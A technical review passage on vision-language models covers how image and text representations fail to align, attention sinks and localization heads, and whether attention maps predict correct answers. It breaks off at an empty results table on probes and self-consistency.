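Neighbour overlap is not enough to show whether a connector can translate one space into the other. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) address that question in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* and argue that the mismatch will persist at any scale because it comes from the data.

They represent each concept by one vector per space. The image vector for "zebra", for example, is the average over many pictures of zebras. Call the vectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$ in one space and $w_1,\dots,w_N$ in the other. A linear map T with $T(v_i)=w_i$ for every concept exists if and only if, for all numbers $a_1,\dots,a_N$,

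$$\sum_i a_i v_i=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sum_i a_i w_i=0$$

A linear map can send each concept's vector $v_i$ in the first space to its vector $w_i$ in the second exactly when every linear relation among the $v_i$ also holds among the $w_i$. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the first space, the same must hold in the second. The condition is necessary because linear maps preserve linear combinations. It is sufficient because a linear map that sends a maximal independent set of the $v_i$ to the corresponding $w_i$ also sends every other $v_i$ to its $w_i$, since the same relations hold in both spaces.

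Shared analogies are not enough. In this example from Gideoni and colleagues, one space has a single dimension and the other has two.

| Concept | First space | Second space |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

A is to B as C is to D in both spaces, because the step from A to B equals the step from C to D. That step is 1 in the first space and (1, 0) in the second. But D is four times A in the first space, so a linear map that sends A to (1, 1) must send D to (4, 4), while D's position in the second space is (4, 2). The second number stands for information that the first space lacks, such as the lighting in a photograph or the syntax of a sentence. A linear map from the second space to the first does exist, because it only has to drop that number.

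Gideoni and colleagues then checked real models in two ways. If the cosine similarity between any two images equalled the similarity between their captions, a linear map that preserves distances would exist. The two similarities often differ. Two captions in the COCO photograph collection, "A small bird sits on a branch in a tree" and "A very cute small bird perched on a branch", have a similarity of 0.97, while their photographs have a similarity of −0.06. The gap exceeds 0.4 in about 2 per cent of cases. The table shows the typical difference (root mean square) between pairs of models, relative to the difference between two text models, which is 0.05.

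| Models compared | Relative difference |
|---|---|
| Text model and a smaller text model | 1.0 |
| Image model and a smaller image model | 1.3 |
| Image model and text model | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder | 2.9 |
| Image model and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |
| Text model and CLIP's text encoder | 11.2 |

The gap between an image model and a text model is about three times the gap between two models of the same kind, but those same-kind pairs also come from the same model family. Two image encoders from different families differ by 10.9, far more than an image model differs from a text model, so the measure also reflects how widely each model spreads its similarity values. A mismatch on this measure rules out only maps that preserve distances, and a connector doesn't have to preserve them.

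The other check used analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Gideoni and colleagues took 746 concepts from an existing set of word analogies and collected about five to ten pictures of each, which left 15,455 analogies. For each analogy "A is to B as C is to D", they computed B − A + C and checked whether D was among the ten nearest concepts. All the text models succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time and all the image models less than 45 per cent. The gap arises partly because the set includes countries, cities and words like "unreasonable", which have no distinctive look. Gideoni and colleagues see this as support for their argument, since such concepts carry information in text that pictures do not supply.

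They conclude that no linear map preserves the concepts. But relations that hold in text and fail in images only rule out a linear map from text to images. A connector maps images to text, which is the direction that works in the small example. The analogies are also only approximate in real models. When there are fewer concepts than dimensions, the vectors may have no exact relations, and then a linear map can fit any pairing, including a meaningless one. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that a connector may act as a lookup table, and their strongest evidence comes from a test of whether it does more than that.

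### Concepts missing from the paired data

The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, on image–text data with certain concepts removed. They chose 15 concepts, including zebra, pizza, umbrella and violin, and trained three models, each with five of the concepts missing. For each model, they dropped every training example whose text named a missing concept or whose image CLIP judged likely to show one, which removed at most 9 per cent of the data. They also replaced LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder, which had already learned from captions, with one trained only to classify images.

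The encoder had been trained on all the missing concepts as image categories, and the language model could answer questions about them, such as "What is a horse-like animal with black and white stripes?" The combined model then had to identify what was in about 100 pictures of each.

| Model | Without the concepts (%) | With full data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.5 | 87.3 |
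| Small captioning model, 210 million | 1.2 | 84.0 |
| Small retrieval model, 210 million | 3.8 | 81.0 |

The errors suggest that rough categories carried over but names did not. One model described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, and another called a zebra a black and white striped giraffe. More powerful connectors barely helped the small captioning model, which reached 2.0 per cent with a multilayer network and 2.2 per cent with an attention block.

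The larger model's 21.5 per cent could mean that scale helps, or that some examples slipped through the filter. Gideoni and colleagues at first forgot to filter the spelling "tooth brush", and the roughly 20 pairs they missed made the model detect toothbrushes much more often. A stricter image filter cut the scores by about half. The 20 pairs also give some support to Huh and colleagues, who expected paired data mainly to reduce the number of examples needed. The model can learn the match for a new word from a few examples, but it still needs some.

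Ordinary LLaVA models would rarely show the failure in this pure form, because CLIP was trained on captions about zebras. The failure matters more for things that captions seldom name. A model cannot infer the link between their names and image regions from links it has already learned, so it must rely on the few, noisy pairs in which those names appear.

A related experiment had a more favourable result. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) kept an image encoder and a language model frozen and trained only the connector, on questions such as "Is there a parrot in this image?" The training data named 1,216 specific categories but none of the 53 broader ones, such as "bird". The models still recognized birds in new pictures better than chance. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that "crow" went with pictures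 of kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus, performance fell to chance. Shuffling labels within a category, so that "crow" went with penguins, did not lower performance.

The two results are compatible. "Bird" covers parrots and crows. The connector had already learned to place pictures of both near their names, and the language model had learned that both are birds. The connector had no such examples for "zebra". Xu and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, which are easier than naming an object unprompted.

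*Modal Aphasia* (2025) tested models that both read and generate images. After training on invented names for visual concepts, the models could accurately draw new combinations of those concepts but described the same concepts poorly in words.

Gideoni and colleagues attribute their result to information that only one kind of data contains. In an earlier version of the work, *Misalignment Between Vision-Language Representations in Vision-Language Models*, they reported the same zebra failure but attributed it to text vectors that cluster by features such as the first word of a sentence. The failure alone therefore does not show what causes it.

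### Comparing 37 vision encoders

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether the mismatch also explains known failures by training 37 LLaVA models, each with a different vision encoder of the same architecture. Eleven were standard pretrained encoders, and 26 were versions that others had fine-tuned for tasks such as detecting watermarks or reading chest X-rays. The researchers measured the neighbour overlap between each encoder and the language model, and compared it with the finished model's scores on four benchmarks of these failures, such as miscounting. Models with more overlap tended to score higher. On two benchmarks that mainly test reasoning, the correlation was close to zero.

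This is a correlation because nobody changed the overlap while holding everything else fixed. The encoders differ in their training data and objectives, and an encoder fine-tuned to find watermarks may lose both general visual detail and overlap with text. Gideoni and colleagues argue that the reasoning benchmarks rule out a simple difference in encoder quality. But if models fail those benchmarks because they reason poorly, a better encoder would not raise their scores much either.

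They say they have not shown that fixing the mismatch reduces the failures, and that the mismatch may be only one of several causes. Another earlier version, *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, reports that reasoning and examples in the prompt did not remove the failures. Herbst and colleagues do not cite the work, and no published reply to it seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

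### Visual tokens that lie too close to text

Some researchers think the problem is too much alignment. They start from the modality gap, the tendency of image vectors and text vectors to occupy separate regions of a space that a model has learned for both. According to Gideoni and colleagues, Liang and colleagues (2022) attributed the gap in CLIP-like models to how training starts and proceeds, while Schrodi and colleagues (2025) attributed it to unequal information in images and captions.

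Many developers treat the gap as a defect and try to close it. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue that models that write answers close it too far, and that this makes them describe things the image does not show. They took the vectors of many captions, computed their mean m, and found the directions $k_1,k_2,\dots$ along which the vectors vary most. For a visual token v, they then measured how much of its length lies along those directions:

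$$\text{share}=\frac{\left\lVert\sum_i\big((v-m)\cdot k_i\big)k_i\right\rVert}{\lVert v-m\rVert}$$

The share was high in the early and middle layers of the language model and dropped sharply when they left out the first few directions. Those first directions were nearly the same for every collection of text, so Saini and colleagues take them to be general habits of language with no information about the particular image. Their remedy subtracts them:

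$$v'=v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big((v-m)\cdot k_i\big)k_i$$

In later layers, the token closest to an image patch was often "a", "in" or a punctuation mark before the change, and "bench", "doorway" or "refrigerator" afterwards. A simple classifier trained on the visual tokens also identified objects more accurately at every layer.

Removing these directions, without retraining, cut the proportion of captions that mentioned an absent object from 52.8 to 45.6 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 35.2 to 29.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present (75.1 per cent, down from 77.9), so part of its gain may come from saying less, and the removed directions may have held some information about the image. Qwen2.5-VL mentioned slightly more of the objects that were present. The improvement shows that these directions interfere with answers, but not that training put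 them there to close the gap.

Saini and colleagues measured where visual tokens lie relative to text inside one trained model, while Gideoni and colleagues measured whether concepts have the same relations to one another in two separate models. Adding the same vector to every visual token could move all of them closer to text without changing the distance between any two of them. The patches of a cup can therefore lie among the word vectors and still be no nearer to "cup" than to "a".

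Gideoni and colleagues propose better alignment as a remedy, while Saini and colleagues think some gap should remain. But when Saini and colleagues removed the overlap with general language, the match between words and regions improved, with patches coming to match the right nouns. Neither group measured what the other measured, so it is unknown whether removing the overlap would help a model name a zebra when its paired data never mentioned zebras.

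## Why attention over image patches is noisy

Even if a visual token represents the cup accurately and its key fits the query for "cup" best, the softmax often gives it only a small share of the attention, because the weight is spread over hundreds of patches.

### One patch against 575 others

A 336 × 336 photograph gives LLaVA 576 visual tokens. Let the cup patch score Δ more than each of the other 575, which all have the same score s. Its share of the weight on the image is then

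$$\frac{e^{s+\Delta}}{e^{s+\Delta}+575\,e^{s}}=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+575}$$

With a lead of 4, $e^{\Delta}$ is about 54.6, so the cup patch gets 54.6/629.6, or about 8.7 per cent, of the attention. Each other patch gets only 0.16 per cent, but together they get 91.3 per cent, about ten times as much as the cup patch. The cup patch gets half the attention when $e^{\Delta}$ equals 575, which requires a lead of ln 575 ≈ 6.35.

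Attention is hardest to focus on a small object in a large image, because each patch needs a larger lead when there are more patches, and a small object covers few of them. A photograph twice as wide and twice as high has 2,304 patches of the same size instead of 576, and the lead one patch needs to get half the weight rises to 7.74. If the cup covers 20 of the 576 patches and each has a lead of 4, together they get 66 per cent of the weight.

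Text tokens reduce every patch's attention weight by the same factor, so the cup patch still has 8.7 per cent of the image's share. If that share is a fifth of the total, the cup patch's weight is 1.7 per cent.

Attention weights must add up to one even when no image region fits the word, as with "provides". When a head has nothing to contribute for a word, language models learn to put its weight on an attention sink, often the first token of the text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the sink's key attracts every query regardless of content, while its value vector is close to zero. Weight on the sink therefore adds almost nothing to the output.

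### Attention sinks among the patches

Some visual tokens behave like sinks too. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that LLaVA-1.5 gave high weight to the same few patches whether the word was "knife" or "cup". These patches lay mostly in the background. Their vectors had extremely large values in a few fixed entries, and the start-of-sequence token, a typical sink in language models, had large values in the same entries. In the 7-billion-parameter model they are entries 1415 and 2533. Kang and colleagues compared the largest of these values with the typical size of the vector's D entries:

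$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in D_{\text{sink}}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}x_j^2}}$$

Here $D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of fixed entries, and a token counts as a sink if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20. Blocking the text's attention to the visual sinks hardly changed the model's scores, but blocking the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens lowered them substantially.

They then tried to use the wasted weight. They selected heads that gave the image at least 0.2 of their weight and gave enough of that to patches other than sinks. In those heads, they took 60 per cent of the weight on all sinks, including text sinks, and divided it among the remaining visual tokens in proportion to the weight each already had. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, rose from 62.0 to 63.5, and the proportion of captions that mentioned an absent object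 fell from 45.0 to 43.2 per cent. When they changed every head this way, all scores fell to 0.0 because the model could no longer write answers. The method gives the image more influence but does not correct the match, because proportional division strengthens wrong patches by the same factor as right ones.

Zhang and colleagues investigated what turns a patch into a sink in ten newer models, using test images with a box around the object that each question concerned. They counted a visual token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the weight it would get if the model spread its attention evenly over the image. In a 576-token image, that is at least 17 per cent of the image's total weight on one patch. In seven of the ten models, sinks received between 24 and 81 per cent of the weight on the image in the layer where they were strongest.

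Large vector values identified sinks in some model families but not reliably in Gemma 4. The key's direction identified them in all seven models. After the average image key was subtracted, a sink's key pointed in much the same direction as the key of the language model's text sink. Editing keys in four models confirmed this. Eight random image tokens received 91 to 97 per cent of the weight on the image when given the text sink's key, but at most 9 per cent when given a random key of the same length. A patch can therefore become a sink whatever it shows.

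Next they removed this direction from the sinks' keys and left the queries and values unchanged. The table shows the effect on the same four models. Before the edit, the visual token with the most weight never lay on the object in question.

| Model | Largest share of image weight on one token (%) | Share of the question's attention on the text sink (%) | Images where the top token lies on the object, after the edit (%) |
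|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25 → 4 | 57 → 67 | 47 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24 → 5 | 54 → 68 | 41 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34 → 5 | 44 → 65 | 72 |
| Pixtral-12B | 57 → 2 | 40 → 51 | 16 |

The freed attention weight went back to the text sink, and the weight on the object stayed the same. This contradicts a common account, given for example in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), that visual sinks divert attention from important objects. In these four models, visual sinks mostly took weight that would otherwise have gone to the text sink. Accuracy changed by at most three points. When Zhang and colleagues forced the freed weight onto the image, attention to the object rose up to 2.6-fold, but accuracy did not improve. This casts doubt on redistribution as a general remedy, although the 2025 experiments used older models and changed only selected heads.

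Gemma 4 is an exception. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens, and the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. Image tokens act as sinks instead, but their values are ordinary in size, so they do affect the output. Removing them changed the model's answers and did not make the attention map less noisy.

### Weight per token in text and image

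Text tokens usually get far more weight per token than visual tokens. Comparing total weights would not show this clearly, because an input often has many more visual tokens than words. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, use relative attention per token (RAPT), the average weight of the tokens in a group G divided by the average over all n tokens of the input:

$$\mathrm{RAPT}(G)=\frac{\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\alpha_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i}=\frac{\text{G's share of the weight}}{\text{G's share of the tokens}}$$

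The second form follows because the weights add up to one. A RAPT of 0.6 means that each token in the group gets 60 per cent of the average attention. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual tokens had a lower RAPT than text tokens in every layer.

In an earlier study, *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recorded the same model's attention while it wrote captions and answers for 1,000 image–text pairs. Visual tokens made up 64 per cent of the input. From the third layer on, 85 per cent of the attention weight went to the system prompt (the general instructions at the start of the input), and each of its tokens got 472 times as much as a visual token. The visual tokens therefore shared at most 15 per cent of the weight, so their RAPT was at most 0.15/0.64, or about 0.23.

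Agrawal, KV and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Refining Textual Embeddings*, blame the language model, which learned from text alone before it received any images. The input of Video-LLaVA, the model they studied most closely, has 35 text tokens, then 256 visual tokens, then the rest of the text. In their heat maps, attention is strong over the text at both ends and drops over the visual tokens in between. Zhang and colleagues make a more direct comparison, at least for visual sinks, between InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which share a vision encoder but have different language models. Sinks held 2 per cent of the weight on the image in InternVL3-8B and 24 per cent in InternVL3.5-8B.

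A low RAPT does not prove that the model neglects the image. In the seven models Zhang and colleagues tested that don't have Gemma's limited attention, a single text token took between 40 and 65 per cent of the question's attention. If that weight adds almost nothing to the output, much of the text's apparent advantage has no effect on the answer. RAPT can also change with training, and *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) reports that it rises for visual tokens in deep layers during reinforcement learning.

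### Differences between layers

An attention map varies by layer. In example images from Liu and colleagues, the first layer spread its weight almost evenly over the patches. Layers 6 to 11 put little weight on the image and showed no clear pattern. Layers 16 to 26 concentrated their weight on a few patches, mostly in the region that contained the answer. To find the best layers for a model, Liu and colleagues measured how well each layer's weights separated the patches in human-marked evidence regions from the rest. About 100 examples were enough for a stable result.

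These deep layers still had isolated bright patches far from the evidence. Liu and colleagues attribute them to patches that share textures or edges with the right region. When a patch outweighed all its neighbours more than tenfold, they replaced its weight with the neighbours' average. Visual sinks would also appear as isolated bright patches, and the filter would remove them too.

Yang, Wang and Zhang measured how widely attention spreads over the image. In *DICA* (2026), they rescale the weights on the visual tokens to sum to one, call them $p_i$, and compute the entropy:

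$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Attention spread evenly over 576 tokens has an entropy of ln 576, or 6.36. In the example where the cup patch scores 4 higher than every other patch, the entropy is 6.10, only slightly lower. Yang and colleagues found that entropy in LLaVA-1.5 generally falls from layer to layer but sometimes rises suddenly when attention scatters again.

The match is easier to read in the middle layers than in the last ones. *RECAP* (2026) compared how much attention each text token gave to the whole image in three other models. In the lowest layers, the amount was nearly the same for all text tokens. The middle layers had the useful signal. In the topmost layers, the amount depended strongly on which word came next and became noisy. Pooling all layers made the signal less stable.

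Studies disagree about how attention to the image changes with depth. Chen and colleagues found that it collapses after the second layer, while Liu and colleagues found that it rises gradually towards the deeper layers. Both used LLaVA-1.5-7B, but they measured attention differently. Chen and colleagues averaged layers 3 to 32 over every generated word, which can hide a rise in some layers, while Liu and colleagues plotted each layer for a single predicted token.

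### Localization heads

Heads within one layer also differ, as *VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) showed. The paper introduced an early model that passed words and image regions through one transformer. The model learned from captions, without labels linking words to regions, although a separate object detector had proposed the regions. Li and colleagues tested all 144 attention heads by checking whether the region each head weighted most for a phrase was the one annotators had chosen. Some heads were right remarkably often, and accuracy peaked in the higher layers. The test ignored attention to words, so a head could count as accurate while giving only 10 per cent of its weight to the image, if most of that went to the right region.

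Six years later, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), who had also studied visual sinks, looked for such heads in models that write answers. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, they call them localization heads. They gave each model 1,000 images, each with a phrase that referred to one object, and kept the heads whose total weight on the image was above a threshold. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the threshold was 0.24, which would exclude VisualBERT's accurate heads that put only 10 per cent of their weight on the image.

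They then measured how scattered each remaining map was. They marked the patches with above-average weight and grouped adjacent ones into clusters $C_1,\dots,C_N$. With $P(C_i)$ as the proportion of marked patches in cluster i, the spatial entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

A single cluster of 20 patches has an entropy of 0, and 20 isolated patches have an entropy of ln 20, about 3.0. The procedure lists the ten attention heads with the lowest entropy for each image, then ranks all heads by how often they appear on these lists. It uses no labelled boxes.

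To locate an object, the method smooths and adds the maps of the top three heads, then draws a box around the area with high weight. The table compares this with other methods on RefCOCO, a standard test of finding the object that a phrase describes. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together.

| Method | Correct boxes (%) |
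|---|---|
| Best earlier method without training on the task | 65.0 |
| LLaVA-13B, three heads | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads | 87.2 |
| Shikra-13B, trained to output boxes | 87.8 |
| Ferret-13B, trained to output boxes | 89.5 |
| CogVLM-17B, trained to output boxes | 92.8 |

The original LLaVA's score is especially informative because its training samples did not link phrases to boxes. A model can thus learn a usable match between words and image regions as a by-product of training, and very few heads can hold it. These heads still make mistakes. When LLaVA-1.5 was asked for the third banana from the right, one of its localization heads spread its attention over the third and the fourth.

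### Why averages hide the signal

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads. Suppose three of them put half their weight on the cup patch, while the other 1,021 put none of it there and 1 per cent each on the same background sink. In the average over all heads, the cup patch has a weight of 0.0015 and the sink 0.0100, so the sink appears almost seven times brighter, although no head puts more than 1 per cent of its weight on it.

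The experiments with localization heads show the same effect on a small scale. Averaged over ten models, the overlap between predicted and true object outlines rose from 64.5 with one head to 67.1 with three, then fell to 58.9 with five. Choosing the best heads separately for each image lowered the proportion of correct boxes from 87.2 to 67.4 per cent with LLaVA-1.5-13B. Kang and colleagues explain that a head's attention can form a compact cluster on the wrong object, and only a head that forms such clusters consistently across many images is likely to be responding to the text.

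These experiments identify heads by what their maps look like, which does not show that the model depends on them. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, 2026) tested for this dependence by intervening in two LLaVA-1.5 models and InternVL-3.5 8B. They asked each model to list the objects in a photograph and to give a bounding box for one of them. They also made a copy of each photograph with the object painted out, and kept only the cases in which all three models recognised the object in the original but not in the copy, so that a model could not succeed by guessing from the surroundings.

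The information a model uses to locate an object is in the object's own tokens. Replacing these tokens with an average image token cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's localization score from 35.3 to 5.9 per cent, while replacing as many random tokens left it at 35.1. Shuffling the tokens within the object hardly affected the two LLaVA models, so they seem to draw the box around the object's tokens regardless of their order. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this containerization. In InternVL, however, the same shuffle cut the score from 72.6 to 37.7 per cent, so order matters there.

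To find the heads that matter, they ran the model on 50 pairs of original and edited images. One head at a time, they copied the head's activity from the run with the object into the run without it, and measured how much of the difference this restored:

$$\mathrm{MF}=\frac{P_{\text{base}}-P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}}-P_{\text{src}}}$$

P is perplexity, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The subscripts stand for the run without the object, the same run with one attention head's activity copied in, and the run with the object. A value of 1 means that head alone restores the whole difference.

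Nearly all attention heads had influence scores close to zero. The influential ones were in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL, so a layer range that works for one model can miss the influential heads in another. Naming and locating an object relied on largely different heads. The ten most influential heads for each task had only two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Switching off the naming heads still badly damaged localization. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer from this that the model identifies an object before locating it, though the experiment directly shows only that locating depends on naming. Each image had only one object of the queried category, so the results provide little evidence about how a model chooses between two cups.

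### Choosing heads for each word or phrase

Two methods from late 2026 choose heads separately for each word or phrase, on the grounds that different words may rely on different heads. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, rank heads by how much the score of a generated word would fall if the head could not attend to the image. Blocking every head in turn would take too long, so they estimate the effect from gradients. Let $G_j$ be the rate at which the word's score rises when the head puts more weight on token j, and $\bar G$ the average of these rates, weighted by attention. Each visual token contributes

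$$C_j=\alpha_j\,(G_j-\bar G)$$

and the head's score is the sum of the positive contributions, divided by one minus the attention weight on the tokens that make them. Subtracting $\bar G$ matters because weight taken from one token goes to the others, so a token counts only if it helps the word more than its replacements would. The method sorts the heads by score and cuts the list where the curve flattens. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads.

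Wahba and colleagues then build the map from the gradients of the selected heads instead of their attention weights, so a sink with a lot of weight but no effect on the word stays dark. They also filter out isolated bright patches. In blocking tests on six models, the selected heads affected the generated word more than heads chosen by five other criteria. The maps showed that words without a visible counterpart can depend on a region. For example, when a model was about to write "a horse", the map for "a" already highlighted the horse.

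Park and Han (2026), in *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, select heads for each noun phrase in a caption. They work with models that can both interpret and generate images, and use the maps to train the image generator. They first suppress the sinks, then score every head for the phrase by its total weight on the image and how compact its map is, and average the top K maps $\bar A_{p,k}$ with weights that favour higher scores $s_{p,k}$:

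$$A_p\propto\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{p,k}\,\bar A_{p,k},\qquad w_{p,k}=\frac{e^{s_{p,k}/\tau}}{\sum_{k'}e^{s_{p,k'}/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the best heads dominate. This weighting seems to conflict with the earlier result that a fixed set of heads beats a fresh choice for each image. Soft averaging may reduce the error when a compact map falls on the wrong object, but the published check does not settle whether it does. Park and Han compared their maps with outlines from another model and found that agreement stayed steady as captions grew from three to ten separate facts. They caution that the outlines are imperfect, so the check is better evidence of stability than of accuracy.

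## Whether a good attention map means a right answer

Some attention heads reliably pick out the object that a phrase names, so their maps could be used to check answers. If a model answers "red" to "What colour is the cup?", the answer would seem trustworthy if the map highlights the cup, but not if it highlights the wall. Results from studies comparing maps with right and wrong answers depend on which property of the map was measured: where the attention falls, how compact it is, how much of it goes to the image, or whether the answer still depends on it.

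### Attention on the evidence behind wrong answers

Liu and colleagues, who measured relative attention per token, also checked whether models attend to the wrong place when they answer wrongly. They used Visual-CoT, a dataset of questions about images in which people have drawn boxes around the region that contains the answer. A patch counts as evidence if it overlaps a box. The score by which they ranked layers compares the weights $a_i$, averaged over a layer's heads, of the evidence patches $P^+$ and the other patches $P^-$:

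$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|P^+||P^-|}\sum_{i\in P^+}\sum_{j\in P^-}\mathbb{1}[a_i>a_j]$$

The sum counts the pairs in which the evidence patch has the larger weight. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen evidence patch has a larger weight than a randomly chosen other patch. It is about 0.5 for random weights and 1 when every evidence patch outweighs every other patch.

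AUROC depends only on how the patches are ranked, so it can be high even when attention is very diffuse. When the cup patch scored 4 above 575 equal patches, the AUROC was 1, although 91.3 per cent of the weight on the image lay elsewhere. Sinks also have little effect, because if 20 of 576 patches are evidence, one sink that outranks them all lowers the AUROC by only 1/556, or about 0.002, however much weight it receives.

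The layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B had an average AUROC of 0.84 on 100 questions about text in photographs, and the best four reached 0.92. The figures were 0.73 and 0.88 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and 0.65 and 0.80 for the smallest Gemma 3 model. Liu and colleagues chose the best layers on the same 100 questions, which slightly inflates those layers' scores. After smoothing, maps from the selected layers still scored 0.79 to 0.85 on four sets of questions about documents, receipts, infographics and photographs.

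Liu and colleagues then separated right answers from wrong ones. In both groups, evidence patches got more attention than other patches in the deeper layers. In one example, the model refused to answer although its attention was on the evidence, and in another it named something that was not there. They call this "seeing but not believing", and used the finding to build a method that highlights the attended region. They suggest that expectations from text override the image, or that models underuse the image as language models underuse retrieved documents. Both explanations come from earlier literature, and they do not test either one.

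They plot the comparison as curves but don't give a number for the gap between right and wrong answers. Two other papers measured that gap and got different results. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared the answer's attention to the annotated region with its attention to background windows of the same size, and the curves for right and wrong answers overlapped. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) found a clear difference in the attention between image patches. The region that mattered for the question accounted for 13.1 per cent of this attention when the answer was right and 4.2 per cent when it was wrong. Right answers may therefore depend more on how patches combine information around the evidence than on how much attention the answer gives the evidence directly. Neither result establishes this, because neither paper tested whether changing the attention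 between patches changes the answer.

Results on visual puzzles fall in between. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, accuracy rose with attention to the correct option, but even on the quarter of items where models attended to it most, accuracy stayed well below the human level of over 80 per cent. When models chose a wrong option, they had not attended to it detectably more than to the correct one. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which attention covers the right region but the text gives the wrong attribute, as would happen if a model attended to a cup but named the wrong colour.

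The claim that deep layers find the evidence also has limits. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) reports that attention concentrates near the borders of the image, while the regions people marked as relevant lie nearer the centre. The most-attended patch usually fell outside the marked region, so it is a poor guide to the evidence. The AUROC can still be high, because a few stray patches lower it only slightly.

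### The shape of the map

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether a sharp attention map goes with a right answer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged the attention over all heads and answer words and rescaled the weights on the image to sum to one. They then computed the map's entropy, which is low when a few patches hold most of the weight. They also counted the connected clusters among the patches that held the top 30 per cent of the weight and subtracted one, so a map with a single focus scores 0.

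Neither measure predicted whether the answer was right. Across 3,090 items, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the cluster count (95 per cent interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy. The total matches 1,000 questions about whether an object is present, 90 open-ended prompts and 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations. Using only the attention heads that contributed most to the output, the attention measures explained at most 8 per cent of the variation in correctness.

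The result concerns only the shape of the attention map. A compact cluster on the plate scores the same as one on the cup, so the finding does not contradict Liu and colleagues, who measured whether attention fell on the evidence. The result is also based on averages over many heads, which can hide the few that locate objects.

More detailed features of the maps do carry some information about whether an answer is right. Mann and colleagues gave a small network all of LLaVA's maps, with 576 weights from each of 32 layers, and trained it to predict which answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.725, which here is the chance that it scores a random right answer higher than a random wrong one.

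In about 15 per cent of LLaVA's failures, attention formed one tight cluster on the right object. In about 22 per cent of the correct cases it was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?" A compact map is no advantage for some questions, so pooling different kinds of question can hide a relationship that holds for one of them. But even on the object-presence questions alone, the entropy and cluster measures were no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right.

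Mann and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attention is causally necessary, because hiding the 30 per cent of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They report no comparison with hiding 30 per cent of the patches at random, so some of the loss could come from removing almost a third of any image. Random and targeted masking can have very different effects. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), random masking lowered the score of a model trained to locate evidence by 6.1 points, while masking the regions it attended to lowered it by 47.3.

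### Probes and repeated answers

Mann and colleagues did find signals that predict correctness, most clearly on POPE, a 2023 benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether a named object appears in a photograph. Its makers chose the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the whole collection, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. A question of the last kind, called adversarial, might ask about a fork when the photograph shows only a knife and plate. A model that relies on what usually goes together will wrongly answer "yes". Mann and colleagues used 1,000 adversarial questions.

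A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In the simplest kind, the hidden state $h$ (the vector that a layer has computed for a position) gives a probability that the answer is right,

$$p(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

with $w$ and $b$ learned from answers already marked right or wrong. Mann and colleagues trained on 60 per cent of the examples, used another 20 per cent to choose the layer and settings, and tested on the rest.

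Self-consistency is the share of sampled answers to the same question that agree with the most common one. If seven of ten are "yes", it is 0.7. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, but the researchers sampled ten answers per question, which takes ten times the computation of a single answer. When all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8 per cent of the time.

| Signal, tested on POPE (AUROC) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
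|---|---|---|---|
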